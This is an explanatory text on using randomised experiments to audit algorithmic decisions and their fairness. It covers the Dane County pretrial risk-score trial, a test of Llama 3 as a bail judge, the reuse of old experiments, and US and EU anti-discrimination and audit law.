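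Randomising is easier when an organisation offers extra help but cannot reach everybody. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County in the United States, where a mental health crisis team contacted people who had recently been in jail. The researchers randomly split a list of about 27,000 people into a trial group and a control group. Each month they picked 100 people from the trial group for the team to call.

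An organisation that cannot randomise the treatment may still agree to randomise which of two algorithms makes the decision, or whether a human decision-maker sees an algorithm's advice. An auditor learns less about a new rule from either kind of experiment than from one that randomises the treatment.

### Switching between two approved algorithms

Suppose a hospital has approved two algorithms, A and B, for deciding which patients get a home visit from a nurse after discharge. For each of 10,000 patients, a coin toss determines which algorithm the hospital follows. The good outcome is staying out of hospital for the next 30 days.

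The coin affects a patient's treatment only if A and B disagree. If both would send a nurse, the patient gets a visit however the coin lands, so the hospital never sees what happens to such patients without a visit. Weighting by the assignment probability cannot help, because these patients have zero probability of going without a visit.

The hospital now wants to evaluate a third rule, C. There are only two possible decisions, so wherever A and B disagree, C must agree with one of them. C can depart from both only where A and B make the same choice. Suppose it does so for 10% of patients:

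| | Patients | Outcomes under C that the hospital has seen | Good outcomes under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all agree | 7,000 | 7,000 | 5,600 |
| A and B disagree | 2,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,400 |
| A and B agree, C departs from both | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 8,000 | 7,000 to 8,000 |

In the second row, about half the patients happened to get what C would have given them. About 700 of these 1,000 did well, and each of the 1,000 stands for two patients. The hospital has no relevant outcomes for the third row, so it knows only that C's average is between 70% and 80%. With a yes-or-no outcome, the width of this range always equals the share of people for whom the new rule differs from both algorithms, so even a trial with a million patients would leave the range 10 percentage points wide.

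Fairness comparisons can be more uncertain than the overall average. Suppose half the patients are women, and C differs from both algorithms for 15% of women and 5% of men. The possible averages might then range from 65% to 80% for women and from 75% to 80% for men. The ratio of women's average to men's could be between 81% and 107%, so the hospital could not tell which group would do better.

Outcome fairness is sometimes easier to estimate, because it depends only on the people whom a rule treats. This makes a stricter rule easier to audit than a more generous one. If C only withdraws visits from some patients whom both A and B would visit, the hospital has already treated patients of every kind that C selects, and it can use weights to estimate their success rates. The hospital cannot do this if C sends nurses to patients whom both algorithms leave out.

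The hospital could narrow the range by making an assumption. If doctors were confident that between 50% and 90% of the unseen patients would do well under C, the overall average would be between 75% and 79%. The hospital could also send nurses to a small random sample of the patients whom both algorithms leave out, which would replace the assumption with data.

### A trial of advice to judges

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised advice instead. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail (a deposit paid to get out). The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in dozens of US jurisdictions. It rates the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. According to the Access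 to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, the inputs are criminal history and age, but not race or gender. Another formula combines the scores with local policies to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, county staff calculated the score for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. The researchers recorded whether each person missed a court date, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up. The judge saw the score in 948 of these cases.

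Here, cash bail is the treatment and the score's recommendation is a decision rule. The judge did not assign cash bail at random. The judge read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which might also affect how the person behaved after release. A mock experiment that kept only the cases in which the judge did what the score recommended would therefore suffer from confounding.

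### The effect of the score on the judge

The trial identifies how the score affected the judge's decisions, because only the case number determined whether the judge saw it. In the first year's data, the judge gave signature bonds to 74.8% of people (705 of 943) when deciding without the score and 74.4% (705 of 948) when deciding with it.

There was some movement in both directions despite this near-equality. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions in the full trial shifted modestly towards the score's recommendations. Among people rated 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the score had no statistically significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New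 crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

Danser and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The score may not have distinguished high-risk from low-risk people very well, and bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Like other estimates of the share of responders, this one requires assumptions beyond random assignment.

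A score could also improve decisions without changing the total number of people released. To measure this, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend. The other is needless bail, which is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind directly but not the second, because they cannot observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is an example of the selective labels problem.

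Even so, the trial identifies the change in needless bail. Everyone who would not offend on a signature bond either gets one, which is correct, or gets cash bail, which is needless. Random assignment makes the total share of such people the same with and without the score, apart from chance. If the score raises the share of correct releases by one percentage point, it must therefore reduce needless bail by one point. Imai and colleagues' figures for new crimes illustrate the calculation:

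| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the score, mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points and needless bail fell by 0.7 points. Mistakes of both kinds together fell by 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change, using an updated version of the data.

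This reasoning assumes that the score affects people's later behaviour only through the bail decision. An arrested person who learned of a favourable score might behave differently because of it. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the official ordered a signature bond and said, in front of the arrested man, that this would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Such a remark probably has little effect on behaviour. Imai and colleagues mention a more serious possibility, that the score could influence other conditions of release, such as monitoring.

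### Men, women and race

Imai and colleagues also asked whether the score made the judge's decisions fairer. They used principal fairness, which compares people of different groups who would behave in the same way under each possible decision. They found that the judge was already more likely to require cash bail from men than from women of the same kind, and that the score seemed to widen this gap. It had little effect on the gap between white and non-white men. (The data included too few women to compare them by race.)

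The raw rates of cash bail follow the same pattern:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points, while the gap between non-white and white men fell from about 4.5 to 3.3. But only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, and the increase in the gender gap has a margin of error of about 9 points.

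Imai and colleagues' own estimates included statistically significant increases in the gender gap, mainly when the outcome was a new violent crime, which only 109 people in the sample committed. These estimates rest on stronger assumptions. To work out which kind of person each defendant was, the researchers had to assume that their records captured everything that influenced both the judge and the defendant's later behaviour. Because the judge sometimes heard information they didn't have, they repeated the analysis assuming different amounts of hidden influence. The results were broadly similar, although the estimates for women became much less certain.

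Even if the effect on women is real, it may not be an improvement. The score seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, so it may not have helped the judge distinguish low-risk from high-risk women. Danser and colleagues' summary of the full trial also reports no effect on racial fairness, but it gives no result for gender.

### Following the score alone

A county might also want to know what would happen if it simply followed the score. The trial had no group in which the score made the decision, so researchers must rely on the cases where the judge happened to agree with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often this happened when the judge had not seen the score:

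| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave signature bond | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge gave cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

The judge and the score disagreed in about 30% of cases. By the same argument as in the hospital example, these cases alone would leave the average outcome under the score uncertain by about 30 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by judging every decision against one outcome, what the person would do on a signature bond. The 20.7% of people whom the judge released against the score's recommendation add no uncertainty, because researchers saw how they behaved on a signature bond. The uncertainty comes from the 9.4% (89 people) who got cash bail although the score recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how many of them would have offended if released. The share of all arrested people who would be released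 and then offend if the county followed the score is therefore known only to within 9.4 percentage points.

The other half of the trial helps because the judge saw the score in those cases and agreed with it more often. Only 7.4% of people in that half got cash bail against the score's recommendation. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so researchers can combine them and use whichever gives the tighter limit.

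The difference between the judge's and the score's total mistakes has a range twice as wide, because each unseen outcome changes it by two. If someone in the 9.4% would have offended, the judge was right and the score was wrong, and otherwise the reverse is true.

Even when the data give only a range for the difference between the score and the judge, they can show which one imposes more needless bail. Suppose that three quarters of the 20.7% did not offend. The score would then have imposed needless bail on 15.5% of all arrested people, whom the judge had correctly released. Even if the judge had imposed needless bail on all of the 9.4%, the overall share of arrested people given needless bail would still be about 6 percentage points higher under the score.

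In the real data, with new crimes as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would produce significantly more needless bail than the judge did. The difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant. Overall, their analysis favours the judge if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, and is ambiguous if the two are equally bad.

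They also found that the best way to combine the judge and the score was to show the judge the score only in extreme cases, where the person had high ratings and the flag for violence. This would reduce the rate of mistakes by only about one percentage point.

### A language model in place of the judge

The same method can evaluate an algorithm that was not used in the trial, if researchers can calculate its decision for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an openly available language model. In the prompt, included in the October 2024 version of their paper, they told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and asked it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes. They gave it the inputs to the risk score and asked it to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, with an explanation.

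Llama 3 was harsher than the judge, producing substantially more needless bail overall and among men, women, white people and non-white people separately. The difference in mistaken releases was again generally not significant. This is a good reason not to hand bail decisions to an untested model, but it is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is far behind current models. It also had about a dozen facts about each person, while the judge had the police account and could listen to the lawyers. A prompt that described a different balance of risks might have changed how often Llama 3 chose cash bail.

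### Does the finding about non-white arrestees stand?

In the first version of this analysis, released in March 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the score alone tended to recommend needless bail more often for non-white people than for white people, and that the judge's decisions showed no such disparity. The evidence was weak because the difference was only marginally significant for missed court dates and not significant for violent crime, and the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

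Neither the October 2024 version nor the article published in September 2025 includes this direct comparison between racial groups in its results. Both still compare the score with the judge within each group. Among non-white people, following the score would produce significantly more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, and more mistakes in total. Among white people, the results are ambiguous.

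This does not establish the original claim that the score treats non-white people worse than white people. A result can be significant in one group and ambiguous in the other even if the true differences are similar. The score could also produce equal rates of needless bail in both groups if the judge had been more lenient towards non-white people. The latest version therefore supports a narrower result about non-white people, but not the original claim.

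Even the narrower result comes from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their version of these data "slightly updated", but the share of people who missed a court date went from 29% in Imai and colleagues' paper to 18% in theirs. Their main published results concern new crimes, where the change was smaller, from 28% to 25%.

### Replacing ranges with assumptions

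A related trial in Utah shows how wide the ranges can become. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges did or did not see the same risk score. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested several times stayed in the same group. Utah's judges were much harsher than the score's recommendations. In 52.7% of cases without the score, they required cash bail although the score recommended release. If researchers used only the cases without the score, the range for the share of people who would be released and then offend if judges followed the score would be 52.7 percentage points wide, compared with 9.4 in Dane County.

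Imai, Shin and colleagues obtain single estimates by adding an assumption. Judges in these counties make the first bail decision from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. They assume that among people with equivalent files, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the person would behave. Analysts of ordinary records make the same kind of assumption, but it is more plausible here because the researchers have what the judge saw. The estimates still depend on adjusting well for the contents of the files, including free-text police accounts, which the researchers summarise using a language model's internal representations.

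### Do judges respond to the experiment itself?

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that trials like these may not predict what happens when judges see the score in every case. Most analyses treat each judge's willingness to follow advice as fixed. Raji and Liu argue that it depends on the design of the experiment, and they describe three ways this could happen:

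- **Exposure.** People like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them, but take it into account if it is always there.
- **Capacity.** A judge who sees many high-risk warnings may stop acting on them.
- **Trust.** A judge who sees the algorithm make mistakes may follow it less often.

Judges' exposure to the score is a practical concern in Dane County, where they saw it for half of the eligible defendants during the trial. The county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

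Suppose that when a judge disagrees with the score, the probability that they follow it rises in a straight line from 20%, if they saw a score in none of their earlier cases, to 60%, if they saw one in all of them. In a trial that shows the score half the time, the probability settles at 40%. In the Dane County cases without the score, the judge required cash bail from 25.2% of people and the score recommended it for 36.5%, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. Under these assumptions, the trial would find that the score raises the use of cash bail by about 4.5 points (40% of the difference), but showing it in every case would raise it by about 6.8 points (60%). If more warnings instead make judges less responsive, as in the capacity problem, the trial exaggerates the effect of showing the score in every case.

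The distortion could differ between groups, which matters for a fairness audit. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who saw the score in different shares of their cases. Changing these shares altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but had little effect for white men. The simulations depend on a model of how judges behave, so they do not show that the Dane County judge responded this way. The data also included only 154 non-white women, so a few changed decisions can make a large difference to the estimate for that group.

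Imai and colleagues had looked for this kind of influence between cases, which is the original work's best reply to the criticism. They analysed only first arrests, so that a person's earlier case could not affect a later one. They also tested whether showing the score in some cases affected decisions in others, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu answer that the test could not detect the problem they describe. It shuffled the order in which the judge saw the score, but in every shuffled version the judge still saw it about half the time. The test would therefore miss a judge who had come to ignore the score because of how often it was shown overall.

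Raji and Liu are right about the test, but their criticism does not invalidate all of the trial's results. The comparison of decisions with and without the score still gives a valid estimate for a court that shows the score in half of its cases. The ranges for following the score alone also remain valid, because anyone given a signature bond reveals how they behave on one, whatever influenced the judge. The comparison with an unaided judge is less reliable, because a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may apply the scores' logic even when no score is available.

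Raji and Liu recommend experiments that randomise at two levels, first how often each judge sees the score and then in which cases. A simple version would show the score to some judges in every case and to others in none. This would measure the effect of full use directly, but it would need many judges. With only two, researchers could not tell whether a difference in decisions came from the score or from one judge being stricter than the other.

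## Using old experiments to audit a deployed algorithm

Outside auditors, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, can rarely persuade a court or a company to run a new randomised experiment, but the organisation may already have records of an old one. Enouen and colleagues note that these experiments have become fairly standard in commercial systems such as advertising and recommendation.

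Suppose a job-training provider uses an algorithm to decide which applicants get a place. Four years ago, before it had the algorithm, it tossed a coin to decide whether each of 8,000 applicants, half of them women, got a place, and it recorded who had a job a year later.

If the provider always follows the live algorithm and keeps track of everybody, the auditor can get each group's average outcome from current records, without this experiment. The experiment can help the auditor estimate what would have happened to the same people without a place, or under a different rule, which those records do not show.

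### The audit step by step

1. Obtain the individual records of the experiment, including each person's features before the coin toss, group, assignment, assignment probability and outcome.
2. Obtain the live algorithm's decision on every participant.
3. Check that the developers did not use these records to train or adjust the algorithm.
4. Replay the algorithm over the records, as in any mock experiment.
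5. Report each group's results with confidence intervals.
6. Compare the replayed results with what has happened to people since the algorithm went live.

The first step requires individual records, not just published summaries, because replay needs a separate decision for each participant. These records are sensitive, so the provider may insist that the auditor analyse them on the provider's computers.

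For the second step, the auditor can submit each participant's features to the algorithm and record the answer. This doesn't require the code, which companies rarely share. But a company could recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a fairer rule, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. An auditor can guard against this by mixing in the records of recent applicants and checking the answers against the decisions those people received. Resubmitting some records at the end would show whether the algorithm had changed during the audit. If the provider accepts the 500 highest scores each month, the auditor also needs the scores and a fixed cut-off, since each decision depends on who else applied.

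The third step is harder to verify from outside. The experiment is the provider's best evidence about who benefits from training, so the algorithm's developers had a good reason to use it. The auditor can ask for dated records of how the algorithm was trained and for any participants the developers set aside. If there are none, the replay will probably make the algorithm look better than it is.

The last step is to check whether the old experiment's results still hold. Suppose the replay implies that 46% of women applicants would have a job after a year, but the live figure is 38%. The auditor should explain the difference before trusting the replay of any other rule. If the two figures matched, that would be reassuring but incomplete evidence, because the live data can't show how the people selected would have done without a place.

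### Different applicants and different times

One explanation for such a difference is that the applicants have changed. Suppose that 80% of the women in the experiment had recent work experience, compared with 40% of women applicants today. Under the algorithm, 50% of women with recent experience and 30% of those without it would find a job. The overall share finding a job would then be 46% for the women in the experiment and 38% for today's women applicants.

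The auditor can correct for this by giving each participant an extra weight,

w(x) = P(X = x | S = s, today) / P(X = x | S = s, in the experiment).

This is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for women with experience and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the others. The estimate for today's applicants is the earlier weighting formula multiplied by w:

E[Y_D | S = s, today] = E[ w(X) · 1{T = D(X)} · Y / π | S = s, in the experiment ].

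If the men's job rate is 46% in both periods, the ratio between the groups falls from 100% to 83%. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 matched women, 800 of them with experience, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over 500 women.

Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded features would respond the same way today as they did during the experiment. Random assignment made the treated and untreated participants comparable with each other, but it does not guarantee that they are comparable with people who apply four years later. If the provider used to recruit through libraries and now recruits through job centres that require people to apply, today's applicants may be less motivated in ways nobody recorded. Reweighting also cannot supply outcomes for people the experiment excluded.

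Behaviour can also change among people whose features stay the same. A recession may leave trained people with few jobs to apply for, and a text message that was a novelty in the experiment may be one of many by the time of the audit. Applicants also adapt to algorithms. If they learn that a certificate improves their chances of a place, more of them will get one, and certificate holders will no longer be the same kind of people as in the experiment.

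A small continuing experiment would keep the evidence up to date. If the provider made 50,000 decisions a year and randomised 2% of them, it would have 1,000 new participants annually. This would be too few to compare small groups precisely, but enough to detect a large change in the effect of training.

### When people compete for the same jobs

A deployed algorithm may treat many more people than the experiment did. This can change the outcomes, which breaks the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

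Suppose a town has 1,000 job-seekers, 500 in each of two groups, and 200 suitable vacancies. With no training, 20% of each group get a job. In an experiment, the provider trains 100 people chosen at random. Employers prefer trained applicants and hire 80 of them, and the other 120 vacancies go to the 900 untrained people, about 13% of whom get a job. The provider then deploys a rule that trains 300 people in group A and 200 in group B:

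| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job rate with no training programme | 20% | 20% |
| Job rate predicted by replay | 53% | 40% |
| Job rate with only 200 vacancies | 24% | 16% |

Replay applies the experiment's success rates of 80% and 13% to everyone, so it predicts 467 hires when there are only 200 vacancies. The 500 trained people would take all 200 jobs, with 120 going to group A and 80 to group B. The programme would create no jobs and would move 20 existing ones from group B to group A, although replay suggests that both groups gain.

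This can happen in practice. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly varied the share of young, educated job-seekers offered intensive help across 235 French labour markets. Those offered help were more likely to find stable work than others in the same area, but part of this advantage came at the others' expense, especially where jobs were scarce.

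An auditor without such data can at least add up the predicted outcomes and compare the total with the number of vacancies, loans or beds available. The problem is usually smaller if the live system treats about the same share of people as the experiment did.

### Features missing from the old records

Suppose the provider's algorithm now uses an online aptitude test that did not exist at the time of the experiment. The auditor cannot find out what the algorithm would decide for every participant, but can submit each record with low, medium and high test scores. If the decision stays the same for 85% of participants, the auditor can replay the algorithm over them as usual. The other 15% leave the overall average uncertain by up to 15 percentage points.

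Filling in a typical score for everyone would hide this uncertainty without removing it. The developers presumably added the test because it helps predict who will do well, so participants who would have scored highly probably had different outcomes from those who would have scored badly. Auditors cannot tell the two groups apart from the old records.

### Who chooses the evidence

An organisation that shares data voluntarily can choose what to share. In the earlier example, a rule with a true ratio of 75% had a 12% chance of scoring 90% or more in one experiment. A company with ten independent experiments of that size would have about a 73% chance of having at least one that made the rule look this fair. If it shared only that one, the auditor could do the audit correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

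Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials unless their organisers had registered them publicly at the start. An auditor could likewise ask for a list of every experiment on a product, with each experiment's dates, size and planned outcomes, and then choose which records to examine. A company might still leave some experiments off the list, but it would have to conceal them rather than merely not mention them.

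The company also decided, often years earlier, which outcomes to record. A lender will know whether borrowers repaid, but perhaps not whether they fell behind on rent to do so. A job site may have recorded clicks on advertisements, but not who was hired. Linking participants to tax, health or employment records can fill such gaps, if the law allows it. Otherwise, the audit can cover only the outcomes the company recorded.

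### Is it right to randomise important decisions?

The only new risk in reusing an old experiment is loss of privacy. But the original experiment had to randomise decisions, and the continuing experiments suggested above would randomise more of them.

The main objection to random assignment is that people are entitled to a decision based on their own circumstances. A coin toss could deny a loan to someone who would have used it well, or keep someone in jail who would have returned to court. Medical trials usually require informed consent, but users of a website rarely know they are in an experiment.

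The main argument for randomising is that organisations already impose untested decisions on people. If nobody knows whether a treatment helps, an organisation that assigns it by coin toss does not knowingly give anyone the worse option, and it learns which option is worse. The public may still dislike the idea. In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues found that people often rated a randomised comparison of two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone.

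That preference is hard to defend when there is real doubt about which policy is better. The objection to randomising is much stronger when a decision-maker has good reason to think one option would harm the person. A compromise is to randomise only people close to the algorithm's cut-off, where the case for either decision is weakest. Researchers can use the resulting data to evaluate moderate changes to the cut-off, but not a rule that would select very different people.

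Randomising is easiest to justify when there are too few places for everyone who qualifies. A lottery is then a reasonable way to allocate them, and it produces experimental data at no extra cost. Oregon's health insurance lottery is one example. Montgomery County in Maryland now uses a lottery for four selective middle schools, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. Pupils qualify through standardised tests, and those at more affluent schools need higher scores.

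If the county kept suitable records, an auditor could compare later results for qualified pupils who won and lost the lottery, and use those results to test other ways of choosing among qualified pupils. The auditor would need to account for any differences in pupils' odds of winning. The lottery could not show how pupils below the qualifying bar would have done, so the auditor could not use it to evaluate a rule with a lower bar.

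### The four-fifths rule and US law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another. The standard example of disparate impact is the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling against Duke Power, an energy company. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the company's diploma requirement had little to do with job performance and prevented a disproportionate number of Black employees from being promoted.

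The four-fifths rule entered federal regulation in 1978, when four agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978). Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They may also count a smaller gap if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", but even a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

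An employer that fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises researchers who confuse the rule with the law. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe a typical disparate impact case in three stages. It begins with evidence that a policy disproportionately affects a protected group. The organisation can then defend the policy as necessary for a legitimate purpose. A policy that survives this defence is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

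The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. An April 2025 executive order sought to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, then ordered staff to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). The agency also removed a 2023 document from its website that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact.

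In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that this opinion does not have the force of law. The EEOC planned to repeal the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It sent the repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but does not appear to have published a final rule.

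The four-fifths rule may therefore soon disappear from the EEOC's regulations, but disparate impact will remain part of employment law. Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the legal test for a screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally to AI.

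A separate proposal would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. This could affect auditors more than losing the 80% threshold, because they need those records to compare groups.

The Supreme Court may also change how courts use evidence of unequal results. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a lawsuit by parents who say that Montgomery County designed its admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because these pupils were still well represented compared with the pool of applicants, although their share of places had fallen after the county changed its policy. Balingit explains that the justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates. The answer could depend partly on the choice of benchmark, which is also a problem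 for the no-worse-off measure.

None of these US rules requires outcome evidence from a randomised experiment. The four-fifths rule assesses treatment fairness by comparing selection rates. If an employer's procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines call for evidence that it is valid, such as data showing that it predicts job performance. This is outcome evidence, but it can come from ordinary records.

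### Audits in New York and data access in Europe

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each by the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no pass mark. Because it does not require auditors to find out what happened to applicants afterwards, an audit under this law measures only treatment fairness.

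Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The European Commission's rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. They list the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product, as an example of data that researchers may request. A researcher could therefore request the experiment records needed for a replay, although the platform can ask for changes to the request if providing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

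The Digital Services Act does not cover most banks and employers, but the EU's AI Act covers many of their algorithms because it classes most systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Under the AI Act, regulators can inspect the data used to train and test these systems, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a technical test if the documents are insufficient. The main duties on such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Neither European law requires a company to run a randomised experiment or to report how its decisions affected people. Unlike their counterparts in New York, European researchers and regulators may be able to obtain such evidence where it already exists.

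### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Replay could be most useful at the third stage of a disparate-impact case, when someone has to show that a fairer rule would work just as well. Such alternatives matter under both the old interpretation of the law and the new one. The 1978 guidelines direct employers to choose the procedure with the lesser adverse impact if two are "substantially equally valid". Under the Justice Department's opinion, people bringing a claim would have to identify an equally effective alternative that produces less unequal outcomes.

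Auerbach and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists:

1. Divide the records at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Use the training half to find a candidate rule.
3. On the test half, check whether the candidate achieves better results than the existing rule for each of two groups, and a smaller gap between them. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
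4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median of the p-values. For a 5% significance level, the median must be below 2.5%.

Repeating the division makes it harder to benefit from a single lucky one, as a company could have done in the Boston mortgage example. Auerbach and colleagues prove that a median over many divisions is less open to this manipulation than a single division.

They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care programme. They found that the algorithm could be made much fairer without any loss of accuracy, but could not establish that it could be made more accurate without any loss of fairness. They suggested that regulators could use such results under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal funding. That legal basis is now weaker. The Justice Department has limited its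 own Title VI rule to intentional discrimination, and the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

The test needs each person's features, group and "ground truth" outcome, the fact that determines which decision would have been right. It does not need a randomised experiment if this fact is known for everyone and does not depend on the decision. A lender's records fail this condition because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called the selective labels problem. The training provider has a similar problem because a place on the course may change whether a person finds a job.

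A randomised experiment can fill this gap. For each rule, the auditor replaces the ground truth with the weighted outcomes of the people whose assignment matches the rule. Suppose the provider's test half contains 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and that the candidate rule disagrees with the live algorithm about 400 of the women and 200 of the men:

| | Live algorithm | Candidate | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
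|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a job | 40% | 44% | +4 | 1.0 |
| Men with a job | 50% | 51% | +1 | 0.7 |
| Gap | 10 points | 7 points | −3 | 1.2 |

The standard errors are small because the auditor has centred the outcomes and the two rules usually agree. The candidate still fails because the one-point gain for men has a p-value of about 8%, although the improvements for women and in the gap are clear.

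The analyst may instead allow a small loss. If the candidate only had to keep 98% of the men's job rate, the analyst would compare 51% with 49%. The difference would be almost three standard errors, and the candidate would pass on this division of the data. A court would have to decide whether a rule that might lower men's job rate by up to one percentage point is "equally effective", and the analyst should fix the tolerance before seeing the results.

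Passing the test shows that the search method can find a better rule, but it does not identify one. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search again on all the data to produce a replacement. As with cross-fitting, that final rule will be untested, so a claimant who must name a specific alternative would also need to test it on fresh hold-out data.
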